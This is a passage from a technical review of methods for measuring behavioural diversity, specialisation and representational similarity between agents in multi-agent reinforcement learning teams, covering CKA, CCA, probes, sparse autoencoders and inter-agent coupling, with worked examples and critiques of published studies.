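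Teammates had similar diagnostic curves in both tasks. Khlifi and colleagues infer that the agents had learned "similar or redundant policies", which they attribute to parameter sharing. The curves alone cannot support that inference, because agents with different policies can have similar curves. For example, an agent that always moves left and one that always moves right both have an entropy of 0, and two cooks may use "interact" equally often even if one loads onions and the other serves soup. Agents with identical policies are also not always redundant.

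### Experiments that control diversity

Measuring diversity in a finished team does not show whether the diversity helped. To test that, researchers can use the rescaled private deviations described earlier to train teams at different fixed levels of SND, then compare the teams.

Bettini and colleagues built a task in which the best team's SND is known in advance. Four agents sit in a rowing boat, two on each side, and have to turn it to a given heading. A forward push from the left turns the boat the opposite way from a forward push from the right, and the agents cannot observe which side they are on. Forces range from −1 to 1. In the best team, the distance is therefore 0 between agents on the same side and 2 between agents on opposite sides, which gives an SND of 1.33.

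Teams trained with a diversity target of 1.33 earned the highest reward over three seeds, and teams with targets of 0.5 and 2 did worse. Teams with unconstrained diversity reached a similar solution but took longer to find it. A single shared network with agent IDs could in principle represent both roles, but it converged to a worse solution. The distance matrix confirmed that the teams at 1.33 had formed the expected pairs, which can't be determined from the score alone.

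The best diversity target is rarely known in advance, and Bettini and colleagues had to try several in two-a-side soccer. For players who could only move, 0.2 worked better than 0.1 or 0.5. For players who could also turn and kick, 0.75 gave the fastest recovery when strong opponents appeared. The higher value partly reflects the larger set of actions, so the two targets can't be compared directly. In teams with identical policies, both players usually ended up chasing the ball. In the more diverse teams, one player would run towards the goal while the other dribbled and then passed.

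In the five-a-side version, the researchers also played their best diverse team against their best team with identical policies. Both had scored in nearly every match against the scripted opponent used in training. The diverse team won 50.6% of 10,000 matches and lost or drew the rest. It also had more possession and spent more time in the other team's half. The large number of matches makes the comparison between these two teams precise, but it covers only one team from each method.

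These experiments are causal evidence that the amount of diversity affects learning. They do not show which differences matter, because the constraint fixes only the average amount of diversity, and training determines how the agents differ. The researchers found the goalkeeper and the passing only by watching the matches and inspecting the policies.

### Predicting specialisation from the task

*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether specialisation helps depends on whether agents can do the same work at the same time. Two cooks with two pots and plenty of space can each make whole soups alone, but if they have to queue for one pot, it makes more sense to divide the work. Designers often assume that specialisation helps, and some give the agents in language-model teams fixed roles for that reason.

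Their prediction adapts Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for how much extra processors speed up a program. If subtask i takes a fraction f_i of the total time, and a second agent speeds it up by a factor s_i, then

S = 1 / Σ_i (f_i / s_i)

With two agents, s_i is 2 if both can do the subtask at once and 1 if only one can. S is therefore 2 if the cooks can do everything in parallel. If half the time is spent on work that only one cook can do at a time, S falls to 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33. The researchers expect more specialisation when S is lower.

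Specialisation was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two cooks' proportions of seven high-level actions, such as picking up an onion or serving a soup. JSD is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if the cooks have no actions in common. Because JSD only measures how often the cooks took each action, a JSD of 1 shows that they divided the work, but not that either is unable to do the other's job.

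The first experiment used 3,200 Overcooked environments, which varied in layout, equipment and recipe. In each one, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained two separate networks with five seeds and analysed the team with the highest reward. JSD was at least 0.5 in 74.9% of these teams and above 0.9 in 48.9%. It averaged 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two. S and JSD had a moderate correlation of −0.486, in the predicted direction. A classifier using S identified high and low specialisation with 74.2% accuracy, no better than labelling every team highly specialised. However, the researchers had weighted it to treat the two classes equally, not to maximise accuracy.

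Larger kitchens had more specialised teams, so the second experiment fixed the grid at 5 × 5 and trained teams with ten seeds per condition. The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and accuracy on held-out cases rose to 90.9%. The accuracy figure is uncertain because the reported precision and F1 scores are consistent with a test set of only 11 cases, ten of them correct. But the number of pots clearly affected average JSD, which was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

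A third experiment enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy, which for three-onion soup was for both cooks to do everything. With more space to explore, the agents' average JSD rose from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.75 in the largest, while the reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. These teams specialised even though generalists would have done better, so a division of labour is not in itself evidence that the task required one.

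Mieczkowski and colleagues also claim that specialisation increased when the area open to exploration stayed the same, but the evidence for this is weaker. For three-onion soup, average JSD was lowest in the smallest kitchen, but its correlation with size across all seven kitchens was only −0.04. For one-onion soup, the correlation was −0.59, in the opposite direction to the claim. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

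## Comparing the agents' internal representations

Two agents can act alike for different reasons, and an agent can encode information that it never acts on. Researchers compare the agents' representations to find such cases. Most methods reduce a pair of layers to a single similarity score. This score is easy to calculate, but people can read too much into it, because two agents can score almost 1 even when one lacks half of what the other encodes.

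### From activations to scores

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run both agents on the same n observations and record the activations of a chosen layer. This gives each agent a table with one row per observation and one column per unit. Row 12 must come from the same observation in both tables, but the layers can differ in width.
2. Centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average from its column.
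3. Score every layer of one agent against every layer of the other.
4. Repeat the calculation on the controls, such as untrained agents and agents re-paired across teams, and report those scores next to the real one.

Centring matters because many networks use units whose outputs never go below zero. Suppose one cook has a unit that tracks its own position and another has a unit that tracks its partner's. The two positions are unrelated, each is either +1 or −1, and each unit outputs the position it tracks plus 10. The CKA formula below gives these units a similarity of 0 with centring but 0.98 without it, because both outputs are always close to 10.

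Comparing each layer of one agent with each layer of another produces a grid of similarity scores, nine if both agents have three hidden layers. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* tries two ways of reducing such a grid to one score. Averaging the whole grid gives the language model phi-4 a similarity of only 0.92 with itself, because the average includes comparisons between its early and late layers. Matching each layer with its most similar counterpart before averaging gives every model a similarity of 1 with itself. Policy networks are usually shallow enough for researchers to report the whole grid, which is better than a single score because the same score can mean different things at different depths.

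*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) found that image networks trained on different datasets had similar early layers but different later ones. Teammates with different jobs might follow the same pattern. But similar early layers are weak evidence of shared learning, since randomised networks also had high scores. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) found high CKA scores between the early layers of a network trained on random labels and those of a normally trained one, even though the two networks' filters in those layers were drastically different.

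### What each method compares

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the method used in the brain study of paired participants, compares two agents without matching their individual units. For each agent, it builds a table of how differently the agent represents each pair of observations, then correlates the two tables. The researcher chooses how to measure these differences, for example by Euclidean distance or by the correlation between two activation patterns.

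Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of one agent's units and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the probe set. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which the activations vary least, usually keeping 99% of the variance, on the assumption that the rest is noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight in the average to the sums that account for more of the activations.

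Procrustes distance measures how far apart two tables of activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other. If X and Y are centred tables, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is

d² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The squared distance runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2 for no overlap. If one layer is narrower, the researcher can pad its table with columns of zeros.

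Like RSA, linear CKA compares how each agent arranges the observations, but it measures similarity by inner products. This gives it a short formula, explained in the next part.

Model stitching tests whether one agent's later layers can use another agent's representation. The researcher runs agent 1 up to a chosen layer, passes the activations through a small trained connector and feeds the result into the remaining layers of agent 2, keeping both agents' weights frozen. If the combination performs as well as agent 2 did, agent 1's layer contains what agent 2's later layers need. Stitching can succeed from agent 1 to agent 2 but fail in the other direction. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* notes that it also takes far more computation than a similarity score, because every pair needs its own connector. A powerful connector might learn part of the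 task itself, so a linear one is safer, and stitching from an untrained agent gives a useful baseline.

Each method treats some differences between layers as meaningless. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list these invariances for more than 30 measures. For the methods above, applied to centred activations, they are:

| Method | Rotating or reordering the units | Scaling the whole layer | Stretching one direction more than others |
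| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| CCA | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| SVCCA | no effect | no effect | can change the score |
| Procrustes, after scaling | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Linear CKA | no effect | no effect | changes the score |
| Stitching with a linear connector | no effect | no effect | no effect |

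Researchers disagree about the last column. The argument for CCA is that a network's next layer can undo any stretching if its weights change to match, so two networks can compute the same function with differently stretched layers. Kornblith and colleagues reply that stretching affects training. Networks learn fastest along the directions in which activations vary most, and these directions tend to be similar in networks trained from different seeds.

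Kornblith and colleagues also prove that if a layer has at least as many units as there are observations, any measure that is unaffected by invertible linear transformations, such as CCA, gives the same score to every representation of full rank. Two cooks with 256 units each, compared on 200 observations, would generally get a perfect CCA score whatever they had learned.

Neither CKA nor CCA is fully satisfactory for determining which agent knows what. CKA gives little weight to facts that an agent encodes faintly, even though they are still available to it, but CCA gives full weight to any faint direction in the representation, even one that is only noise.

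### Linear CKA on four observations

If X and Y are the two centred tables, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. YᵀX contains the covariance of every unit in one agent with every unit in the other, multiplied by a constant. The numerator is therefore large when the agents' units vary together, and the denominator corrects for how much each agent's units vary overall.

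Suppose a cook's own position and its partner's position can each be left (−1) or right (+1), and the probe set contains each of the four combinations once. A "full" agent has one unit for its own position and one for its partner's. An "own-only" agent has only the first unit, and a "partner-only" agent has only the second.

For the full agent, XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so its norm is √(16 + 16), or 5.66. Rotating the agent's two units mixes the positions but leaves the norm unchanged. Comparing the agent with its rotated copy gives a score of 32 / (5.66 × 5.66) = 1.

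For the full agent and the own-only agent, YᵀX is (4, 0) and YᵀY is 4, so the score is 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71. The full agent also scores 0.71 against the partner-only agent. The own-only and partner-only agents score 0 against each other because their units are uncorrelated.

CKA is awkward for describing a whole team, as these three scores show. If we treat 1 − CKA as a distance, the full agent is 0.29 from each of the other two, which are 1 apart. This breaks the triangle inequality, so two agents that both resemble a third may have nothing in common with each other. The average of the three scores is 0.47, which does not describe any of the pairs.

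Multiplying the full agent's own-position unit by ten gives XᵀX diagonal entries of 400 and 4, with a norm of 400.02, and changes YᵀX for the own-only agent to (40, 0). The score is then 1,600 / (400.02 × 4), or 0.99995. Only doubling the unit would still raise the score from 0.71 to 0.97.

The stretched agent has lost no information. Its second unit still gives the partner's position exactly, and its next layer could use that to decide whether to give way in a corridor. The own-only agent has no information about the partner's position in this layer. A researcher who concluded from the score of nearly 1 that the agents have equal knowledge would miss the one difference that matters for working together.

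Standardising each unit would fix this example but not the general problem. If we rotate the stretched agent's units by 45 degrees, both mostly track its own position and vary by the same amount. Subtracting one from the other still recovers the partner's position exactly, but standardising them no longer changes the score.

The other measures do not solve the problem either. Here RSA correlates squared Euclidean distances, and a lower Procrustes value means greater similarity:

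| Pair of agents | Linear CKA | RSA | Squared Procrustes distance | Mean squared CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full and its rotated copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Full and own-only | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Own-only and partner-only | 0 | −0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| Stretched and own-only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Stretched and full | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1 |

The stretched and full agents both encode their own position and their partner's, while the own-only agent encodes only its own. Yet CKA, RSA and Procrustes all score the stretched agent as closer to the own-only agent than to the full agent. CCA gives both pairs a perfect score, because it averages over the units of the smaller layer and the other two agents encode everything the own-only agent does. SVCCA has the further problem that its usual 99% cut-off removes the partner's position from the stretched agent before the comparison,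 because the agent's own position accounts for 99.01% of the variance.

Stitching does distinguish the pairs. A linear connector from the stretched agent to the full agent only has to divide one unit by ten. No connector from the own-only agent can supply the partner's position, so the stitched agent fails wherever the right action depends on that position. Linear probes would reveal the same difference with less work, if the researcher thought to test for the partner's position.

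### How CKA performs in reliability tests

The worked example is a small case of a general result. After centring, stretching the own-position unit by ten is the same as moving the two "left" observations 18 units away from the two "right" ones. Davari and colleagues prove what happens when part of a representation moves like this. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered copy approaches

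ρ / (1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / E‖x‖² · √d

Here ρ is the share of observations that stay in place, m is their average activation, E‖x‖² is the average squared size of all activations, and d is the effective number of dimensions. In the example, these terms are 1, ½ and √2, which gives 0.71, consistent with the table.

The limit can be much lower with a large probe set. Suppose that one observation out of 10,000 moves, that it started at a typical distance from the average, and that d is 25. The limit is then about 0.0005, so two agents could have identical activations on the other 9,999 observations and still score close to 0.

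Davari and colleagues took an image network's activations for 10,000 images and moved those for one class away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and altered activations fell to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for just one image also reduced CKA drastically, but they had to be moved much farther.

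They then trained a network to change its CKA scores while keeping its outputs the same. Its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5% when they made all its layers look alike, and to 85.4% when they made them look different. They also shaped the grid of scores into a Christmas tree and a goblin, losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. In the one altered network they inspected, training had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

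Ordinary training is not designed to manipulate CKA, and Davari and colleagues say that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. But agents often encounter rare, important events. If one cook's activations jump when it picks up a dish and its teammate's jump less, the difference could lower their CKA score even if their representations of all other observations are arranged alike. A few observations that produce a strong response in both agents can also inflate the score for the whole probe set. A simple check is to calculate CKA separately for observations with and without a dish, and again after removing the observations with the largest activations.

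In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) asked whether similarity measures respond to changes that matter and ignore those that don't. To test whether the measures ignore changes that don't matter, they compared layers of BERT language models trained from different seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer in its own model. CKA did better, rating the first model's layer 7 as closer to the other model's layer 7 than to its own model's layers 4 and 10. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' original reason for recommending CKA, which was that it could match corresponding layers across separately trained networks.

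CKA was poor at detecting lost information. Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those along which the activations varied least, and tracked how well a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two models trained from different random seeds.

| Measure | Share of directions deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% by chance) |
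| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not register a change until the layer had lost more than half of its advantage over chance. A comparison with agents from other seeds uses the same kind of threshold, so a cook could lose much of what it encodes about its partner and still look like an ordinary variant of the same agent under CKA.

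In further tests with 30,480 examples, Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance was the most consistent in performing well. In some cases, however, no measure predicted differences in performance on unfamiliar data better than chance. Procrustes is therefore useful alongside CKA, and Davari and colleagues also recommend using several measures. But an agent may still be missing a fact when the two measures agree, since both give the same wrong result for the stretched agent.

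*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of the benchmark's six tests check whether differences in representation follow differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three use groups of networks that should differ because the researchers trained them with different proportions of random labels, different misleading shortcuts or different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether layers farther apart in a network are less similar.

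*ReSi* uses only classifiers, but its method would suit a team well. A researcher could train groups of cooks that see their partner's position in all, half or none of their training episodes, using several seeds per group. If CKA scores do not separate these groups when all the cooks process the same fully visible observations, CKA is not a suitable measure for finding out which teammate tracks the other. The researcher would also need to check the cooks' behaviour, because a cook that can see its partner may still learn to ignore it.

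More recent work has reduced some of these concerns but not removed them. *POUR* (2025), a study of how to make networks forget, includes a proof that mild uneven stretching changes CKA only slightly. In the worked example, the full agent scores 0.995 against its original after one unit is stretched by 10%. The practical effect therefore depends on how unevenly two agents weight what they encode, which the proof cannot establish. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports consistent trends across four versions of CKA and both ways of summarising the grid. Its conclusions therefore do not depend on one formula, but all four versions belong to the same family and could share a blind spot.

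### How many observations are enough

Standard CKA overstates similarity when the probe set is small. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated random data as the number of units grows relative to the number of observations. For two layers of independent random noise, each with p equally variable units, the expected score over n observations is roughly p / (n + p). With 64 units, that is 0.5 for 64 observations, 0.09 for 640 and 0.01 for 6,400.

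Real layers usually have fewer effective dimensions than units, which reduces the inflation. But consecutive steps of an episode are nearly identical, so 6,400 steps from ten episodes contain far fewer than 6,400 independent observations. Sampling a few steps from each of many episodes is better than recording a few episodes in full.

A debiased version of CKA largely removes the inflation by leaving out each observation's similarity to itself. Its scores can range from −1 to 1, so unrelated layers average around 0 instead of always scoring above 0. The correction is meant for probe sets that are random samples from a larger population. It is unsuitable if a few constructed scenes are the whole population of interest. On the four observations above, for example, it changes the scores of 0.71 and 0 to 0.5 and −0.5. If the same four situations appear many times in a large sample, the debiased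 scores are again about 0.71 and 0.

The kernel also affects the required sample size. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives more weight to observations that are close together, and its bandwidth sets how close they must be. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found that linear CKA was stable with 10,000 images, while CKA with a narrow RBF kernel still varied slightly more with 30,000. Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, so linear CKA is a reasonable default for small policy networks.

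Memory is rarely an obstacle to computing CKA for agents with a few hundred units each. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) proposes calculating CKA in small batches because storing the activations of large image networks for a whole dataset takes too much memory. For smaller agents, the researcher can instead accumulate XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX as the observations arrive, then correct for the mean activations at the end.

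### Reinforcement learning and the gap for teammates

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly used these comparisons to study one agent at a time or different learning algorithms. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) uses linear CKA to compare agents based on active inference, a theory of action from neuroscience, with a deep Q-network, a standard single-agent method. The paper warns that CKA can underestimate the similarity between layers of different types, such as convolutional and deconvolutional ones, so it discusses only how the scores vary in those cases. The same caution applies when one agent on a team processes images and another receives a list of coordinates.

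In *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) compare a policy network's representations across tasks. They added units that gate the activity of other units, to help the network adapt quickly to new tasks. They count representations as richer if they differ more from task to task, and report that the gated networks had richer representations than standard ones. Low similarity between tasks is a sign of success in that setting. Low similarity between two agents with different roles could also be a sign of success, so a low score between teammates does not in itself mean that training has gone wrong.

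*RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on why online reinforcement learning forgets less, describes both standard CKA and a local variant that counts only pairs of observations that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both representations. The local variant could show whether two cooks on a team group the same situations together, even if they place those groups at different distances. However, it leaves out pairs that are neighbours for only one cook, and these may be the situations that only the other cook tells apart.

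Published comparisons of the hidden layers of teammates trained together seem to be very rare. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* comes closest, but it studies language models that did not learn as a team. It measures their similarity on general text, mathematics problems and factual questions, separately from the games they played together. Hu and colleagues compared agents trained together, but their method encodes the agents' action distributions, not their hidden layers.

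There is therefore no established figure for how similar real teammates are, and a CKA of 0.8 between two cooking agents is hard to interpret without controls from the same kitchen. A higher score for real teammates than for re-paired agents would not identify what the teammates share. Teammates who score no higher may still encode the same facts about each other in directions with too little variance to affect the score.

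## Finding what each agent encodes about the task and its teammates

Researchers can test whether an agent encodes a specific fact by fitting a linear probe to its activations. Repeating the test for each agent and each variable produces a table of what each agent encodes. A similarity score between two agents cannot identify these facts.

### Building a table with linear probes

What the table can show depends on which variables are chosen. An agent's own state, such as whether it is holding an onion, is usually part of its observation, so almost any network's activations will contain it. A teammate's position is a better test when walls or distance sometimes hide the teammate, because the agent then has to remember or infer the position. The teammate's next action is often the most informative variable, since the agent can't observe it in advance and has to predict it.

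The researcher runs each agent on the probe set, records the activations h of one layer and takes the true value of each variable from the simulator. For a yes-or-no variable, the usual probe is logistic regression:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe finds the weights w and the constant b that give the true answers the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. Each agent needs its own probe because the units of separately trained networks do not correspond to one another.

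For a numerical variable, researchers use ridge regression and report R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse. *SkyNet* (2026) probes a card-playing agent for the total of the cards it cannot see, using 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The best version of the agent reached an R² of 0.168 for its opponent's hidden cards and 0.076 for its own, so it encoded only a little information about either total. No other version scored above 0 on both.

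The test data should come from different episodes than the training data. Consecutive steps are so similar that the probe can otherwise score well by recognising the episode. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy for each answer, so a probe that always predicts "yes" on a yes-or-no question scores 50%.

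A high score still means little without a baseline. The network computes its activations from its observations, so the researcher should fit the same kind of probe to the raw observations and check whether it scores lower. A second baseline is a probe fitted to the activations of an untrained network, because a layer of random nonlinear units can make some facts easier to decode with a linear probe.

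### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (Matiisen, Labash and colleagues, 2018) contains an early table of this kind. Three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each. Every agent observed its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents. After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes and fitted probes to predict each agent's final landmark from its own activations and from each teammate's, which gave nine combinations. They fitted a separate probe for each of the 25 time steps, so each episode gave a probe only one example and could not appear in both its training and test data.

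The first set of agents had developed favourite landmarks, and one agent went to the same landmark 99% of the time. A probe could predict that agent's goal almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, whatever the activations contained. The researchers therefore switched to agents whose order was shuffled in each training episode, which discouraged fixed preferences.

In these agents, probes on the first hidden layer predicted the final landmarks with 50–70% accuracy, against 33% by chance. They predicted teammates' goals above chance from the first step and became more accurate during the episode. Probes on the raw observation and the second hidden layer predicted teammates' goals less accurately, and probes on the agents' actions did barely better than chance. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is mainly used to choose actions and loses some of the information about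 other agents. They conclude that the agents had learned to represent their teammates' goals more explicitly.

That conclusion needs another control, an untrained network. A teammate's goal probably depends on which landmark is nearest to it, and a linear probe cannot calculate distances from coordinates. Random nonlinear units could help the probe approximate them, so it might also do better on an untrained first layer than on the raw observation. The researchers compared the hidden layers only with observations, actions and random noise. Their results show that the information was easy to read from the first layer, but they don't show that training was the cause.

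### Shared and specialised knowledge in the table

The figures below are invented for illustration. They are balanced accuracies for two cooks with separate networks, tested on the same pooled observations. Chance is 50%.

| Variable | Raw observation | Untrained network | Onion cook | Dish cook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The cook is holding an onion | 100 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| The pot needs exactly one more onion | 76 | 81 | 97 | 96 |
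| The teammate is nearer to the pot | 68 | 77 | 79 | 95 |
| The teammate is on the left | 100 | 98 | 97 | 71 |

In the first row, the answer is already in the observation, so the result is not evidence of learning. The second row suggests shared knowledge, since both cooks score well above both baselines. In the third row only the dish cook does, which suggests specialised knowledge. The onion cook's 79% is only two percentage points above the untrained network's 77%.

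The last row shows a different kind of specialisation. Both cooks can see which side the teammate is on, but the dish cook's layer loses much of that information, at least in a form a linear probe can read. A researcher who looked only for scores above the baselines would miss this.

The teammate's next action doesn't fit easily into this table because the teammate is the dish cook in the half of the data recorded by the onion cook, and the onion cook in the other half. For this variable, it is better to test each cook on its own observations, with separate baselines.

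High scores are also less surprising if the training rewarded them directly. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains a decoder together with the agents to predict teammates' future movements and rewards from each agent's hidden state. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains an agent's internal summary to reconstruct what another agent sees and does. In one communication task, that reconstruction identified the other agent's action with over 90% accuracy after ten steps. Accuracy was lower in two tasks where the other agent was sometimes out of sight. These results show that the extra objective worked, but they cannot show that agents learn to track their teammates merely by cooperating. To test that, the researcher has to fit the probe after training and leave the agent unchanged.

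### Information that an agent does not use

A probe can find information that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. For example, if the next layer of a cook's network gives zero weight to the unit that encodes its teammate's position, a probe can still read the position from that unit, even though the cook doesn't use it.

To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher can change the activations and see whether the action changes. If the probe's output is s = w·h + b and the researcher wants it to be s*, the smallest sufficient change is

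h′ = h + (s* − s) · w / ‖w‖²

For example, let h be (1, −1), where the first number gives the cook's own position as right and the second gives its teammate's as left, and let the probe read only the second number. Moving the probe's output from −1 to +1 changes h to (1, 1), which encodes the teammate on the right. If the cook gives way when its teammate is on one side of a corridor but not the other, its action probabilities should change. A change to h of the same size in a random direction provides a control.

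A result is more convincing when editing the activations changes the agent's behavior than when it doesn't. The layer may encode the teammate's position twice, and the probe could use one copy while the agent acts on the other, so editing the probe's copy might have no effect. Editing can also produce activations that never occur in play, so it makes sense to keep the edited values within the range recorded in real episodes.

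### From Capture the Flag to Diplomacy

In the best-known probing study of a trained team, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to take the other's flag back to its own base. They counted an agent as knowing a fact if logistic regression could accurately decode it from the agent's internal state. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable early in training, and facts about its teammate's situation did so later. They also found a single unit that was active only when the teammate was holding the flag. These results don't show how knowledge is divided between teammates.

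Probes can only find variables that someone thought to test. Sparse autoencoders reduce this problem by learning their own list of features. An autoencoder of this type converts an activation vector x into a much longer vector

z = ReLU(W·x + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. A second set of weights then has to rebuild x from z. A penalty keeps most entries of z at 0, which encourages each entry to respond to something specific.

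Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to study a language model learning Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game of negotiation and betrayal. They collected 6,400 game records from two training runs of a Qwen3 model. A different model, Gemma, processed the transcripts, and they applied an autoencoder for Gemma. The features therefore describe the text the trained agent produced, not the agent's own activations. They correlated these features with the training step and found, for example, that the agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles.

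They tested whether each description helped other language models tell early samples from late ones. Of the descriptions based on groups of related features, 26 of 29 helped significantly, compared with 9 of 20 based on single features and 3 of 14 summaries written by a language model. The descriptions helped people less reliably. One about switching to foreign languages raised the language models' accuracy by 34 percentage points but lowered people's by 28, partly because several samples contained no such switching.

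The method found behaviour that a list of chosen variables would probably have missed. The agent earned a small reward for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward.

Yan and colleagues then gave an untrained agent a prompt describing ten of the behaviours, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report ten games per condition and a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic matches 20 games per condition. With ten games, the p-value would be about 0.05. They also tested the ten behaviours together, so the result does not show which of them helped.

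Yan and colleagues also compared the two training runs, only one of which improved. From the sixth batch, they could usually tell which run a game record came from with a linear probe on 20 features, although the rewards did not diverge until the ninth. The signal came from a single feature, for correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the failed run did not learn to use this tool correctly. The comparison was between training runs rather than teammates, but a researcher could apply the method to a team that acts through one base network by training a single autoencoder on all the agents' activations and recording which features each agent uses. Agents with separate networks are harder to compare, because feature 500 in one autoencoder has no fixed counterpart in another.

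### Activity that is coupled during interaction

The comparisons so far use a fixed set of observations. Another approach is to record two agents while they interact and check whether their activity rises and falls together, which is called coupling. Coupling can occur even when the agents' representations are not similar.

In the CKA example, one cook encoded only its own position and the other encoded only its partner's, and their CKA on a common probe set was 0. When they work in the same kitchen, the first cook is the second cook's partner, so their two units follow the same variable and correlate perfectly. Conversely, two copies of one network have identical representations, but their activity may be unrelated from moment to moment if they work in separate kitchens.

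Common input is the obvious alternative explanation for coupling, as it was for the early alignment Moerel and colleagues found between people's brains. Timescale matters too. Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022) found in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions* that the activity socially interacting bats shared changed slowly, while the differences between their brains changed quickly. Two cooks could likewise show slow coupling because both are moving through the same stages of an episode. The time-shuffled control would reveal this.

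### Shared and unique subspaces

A 2025 study in *Nature* looked for coupling in mice and artificial agents. According to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the researchers recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of interacting mice. They separated the activity into a shared subspace, for patterns synchronised between the two animals, and a unique subspace, for activity specific to each. The shared subspace was significantly larger for inhibitory neurons than for excitatory ones. Using the same analysis, the researchers found shared dynamics in AI agents as they learned to interact socially.

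UCLA Health calls the analysis a new computational framework but does not name the algorithm. One standard way to find such subspaces is partial least squares correlation, which *Behavioral and brain-wide neural signatures of sundowning in Alzheimer’s disease* uses to relate activity in brain regions to behaviour. For two agents, X₁ and X₂ are centred tables of activations in which each row is one of T moments in the episode. The method calculates their cross-covariance and applies singular value decomposition (SVD):

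C = X₁ᵀX₂ / T = U S Vᵀ

The first columns of U and V give the pair of activity patterns, one in each agent, that vary together most strongly, and the first diagonal entry of S gives their covariance. Later columns give further pairs. A researcher could define each agent's shared subspace as the span of its patterns whose covariance exceeds that of time-shuffled data, and its unique subspace as everything orthogonal to it. Linear CKA uses a matrix of the same form, but normally computes it from two agents' responses to the same observations instead of their activity at the same moments.

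Suppose that each cook has a unit that tracks whether the soup is ready, p, and a unit that tracks something private, a for one cook and b for the other. The three variables are unrelated and each is −1 or +1. If the cooks' activations are (p, 3a) and (p, 3b), then

C = [1 0; 0 0]

SVD finds one shared pattern, the soup unit, which accounts for 10% of each cook's variance, even though neither cook has responded to the other. The result would be the same if they had trained in different teams, as long as both saw the soup.

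The *Nature* study also selectively disrupted the shared components in the artificial agents. Social behaviour fell substantially, although UCLA Health gives no figure. UCLA Health calls this direct evidence that synchronised patterns drive social interaction. The result suggests that the agents use whatever those components encode, which a probe alone could not establish, but it does not show that the synchrony itself matters. Deleting the soup unit would also ruin the cooks' teamwork, because both need to know when to serve. Disrupting unique components with the same variance would show whether the shared ones have a special role, but it would not rule out common input as the cause of the synchrony.

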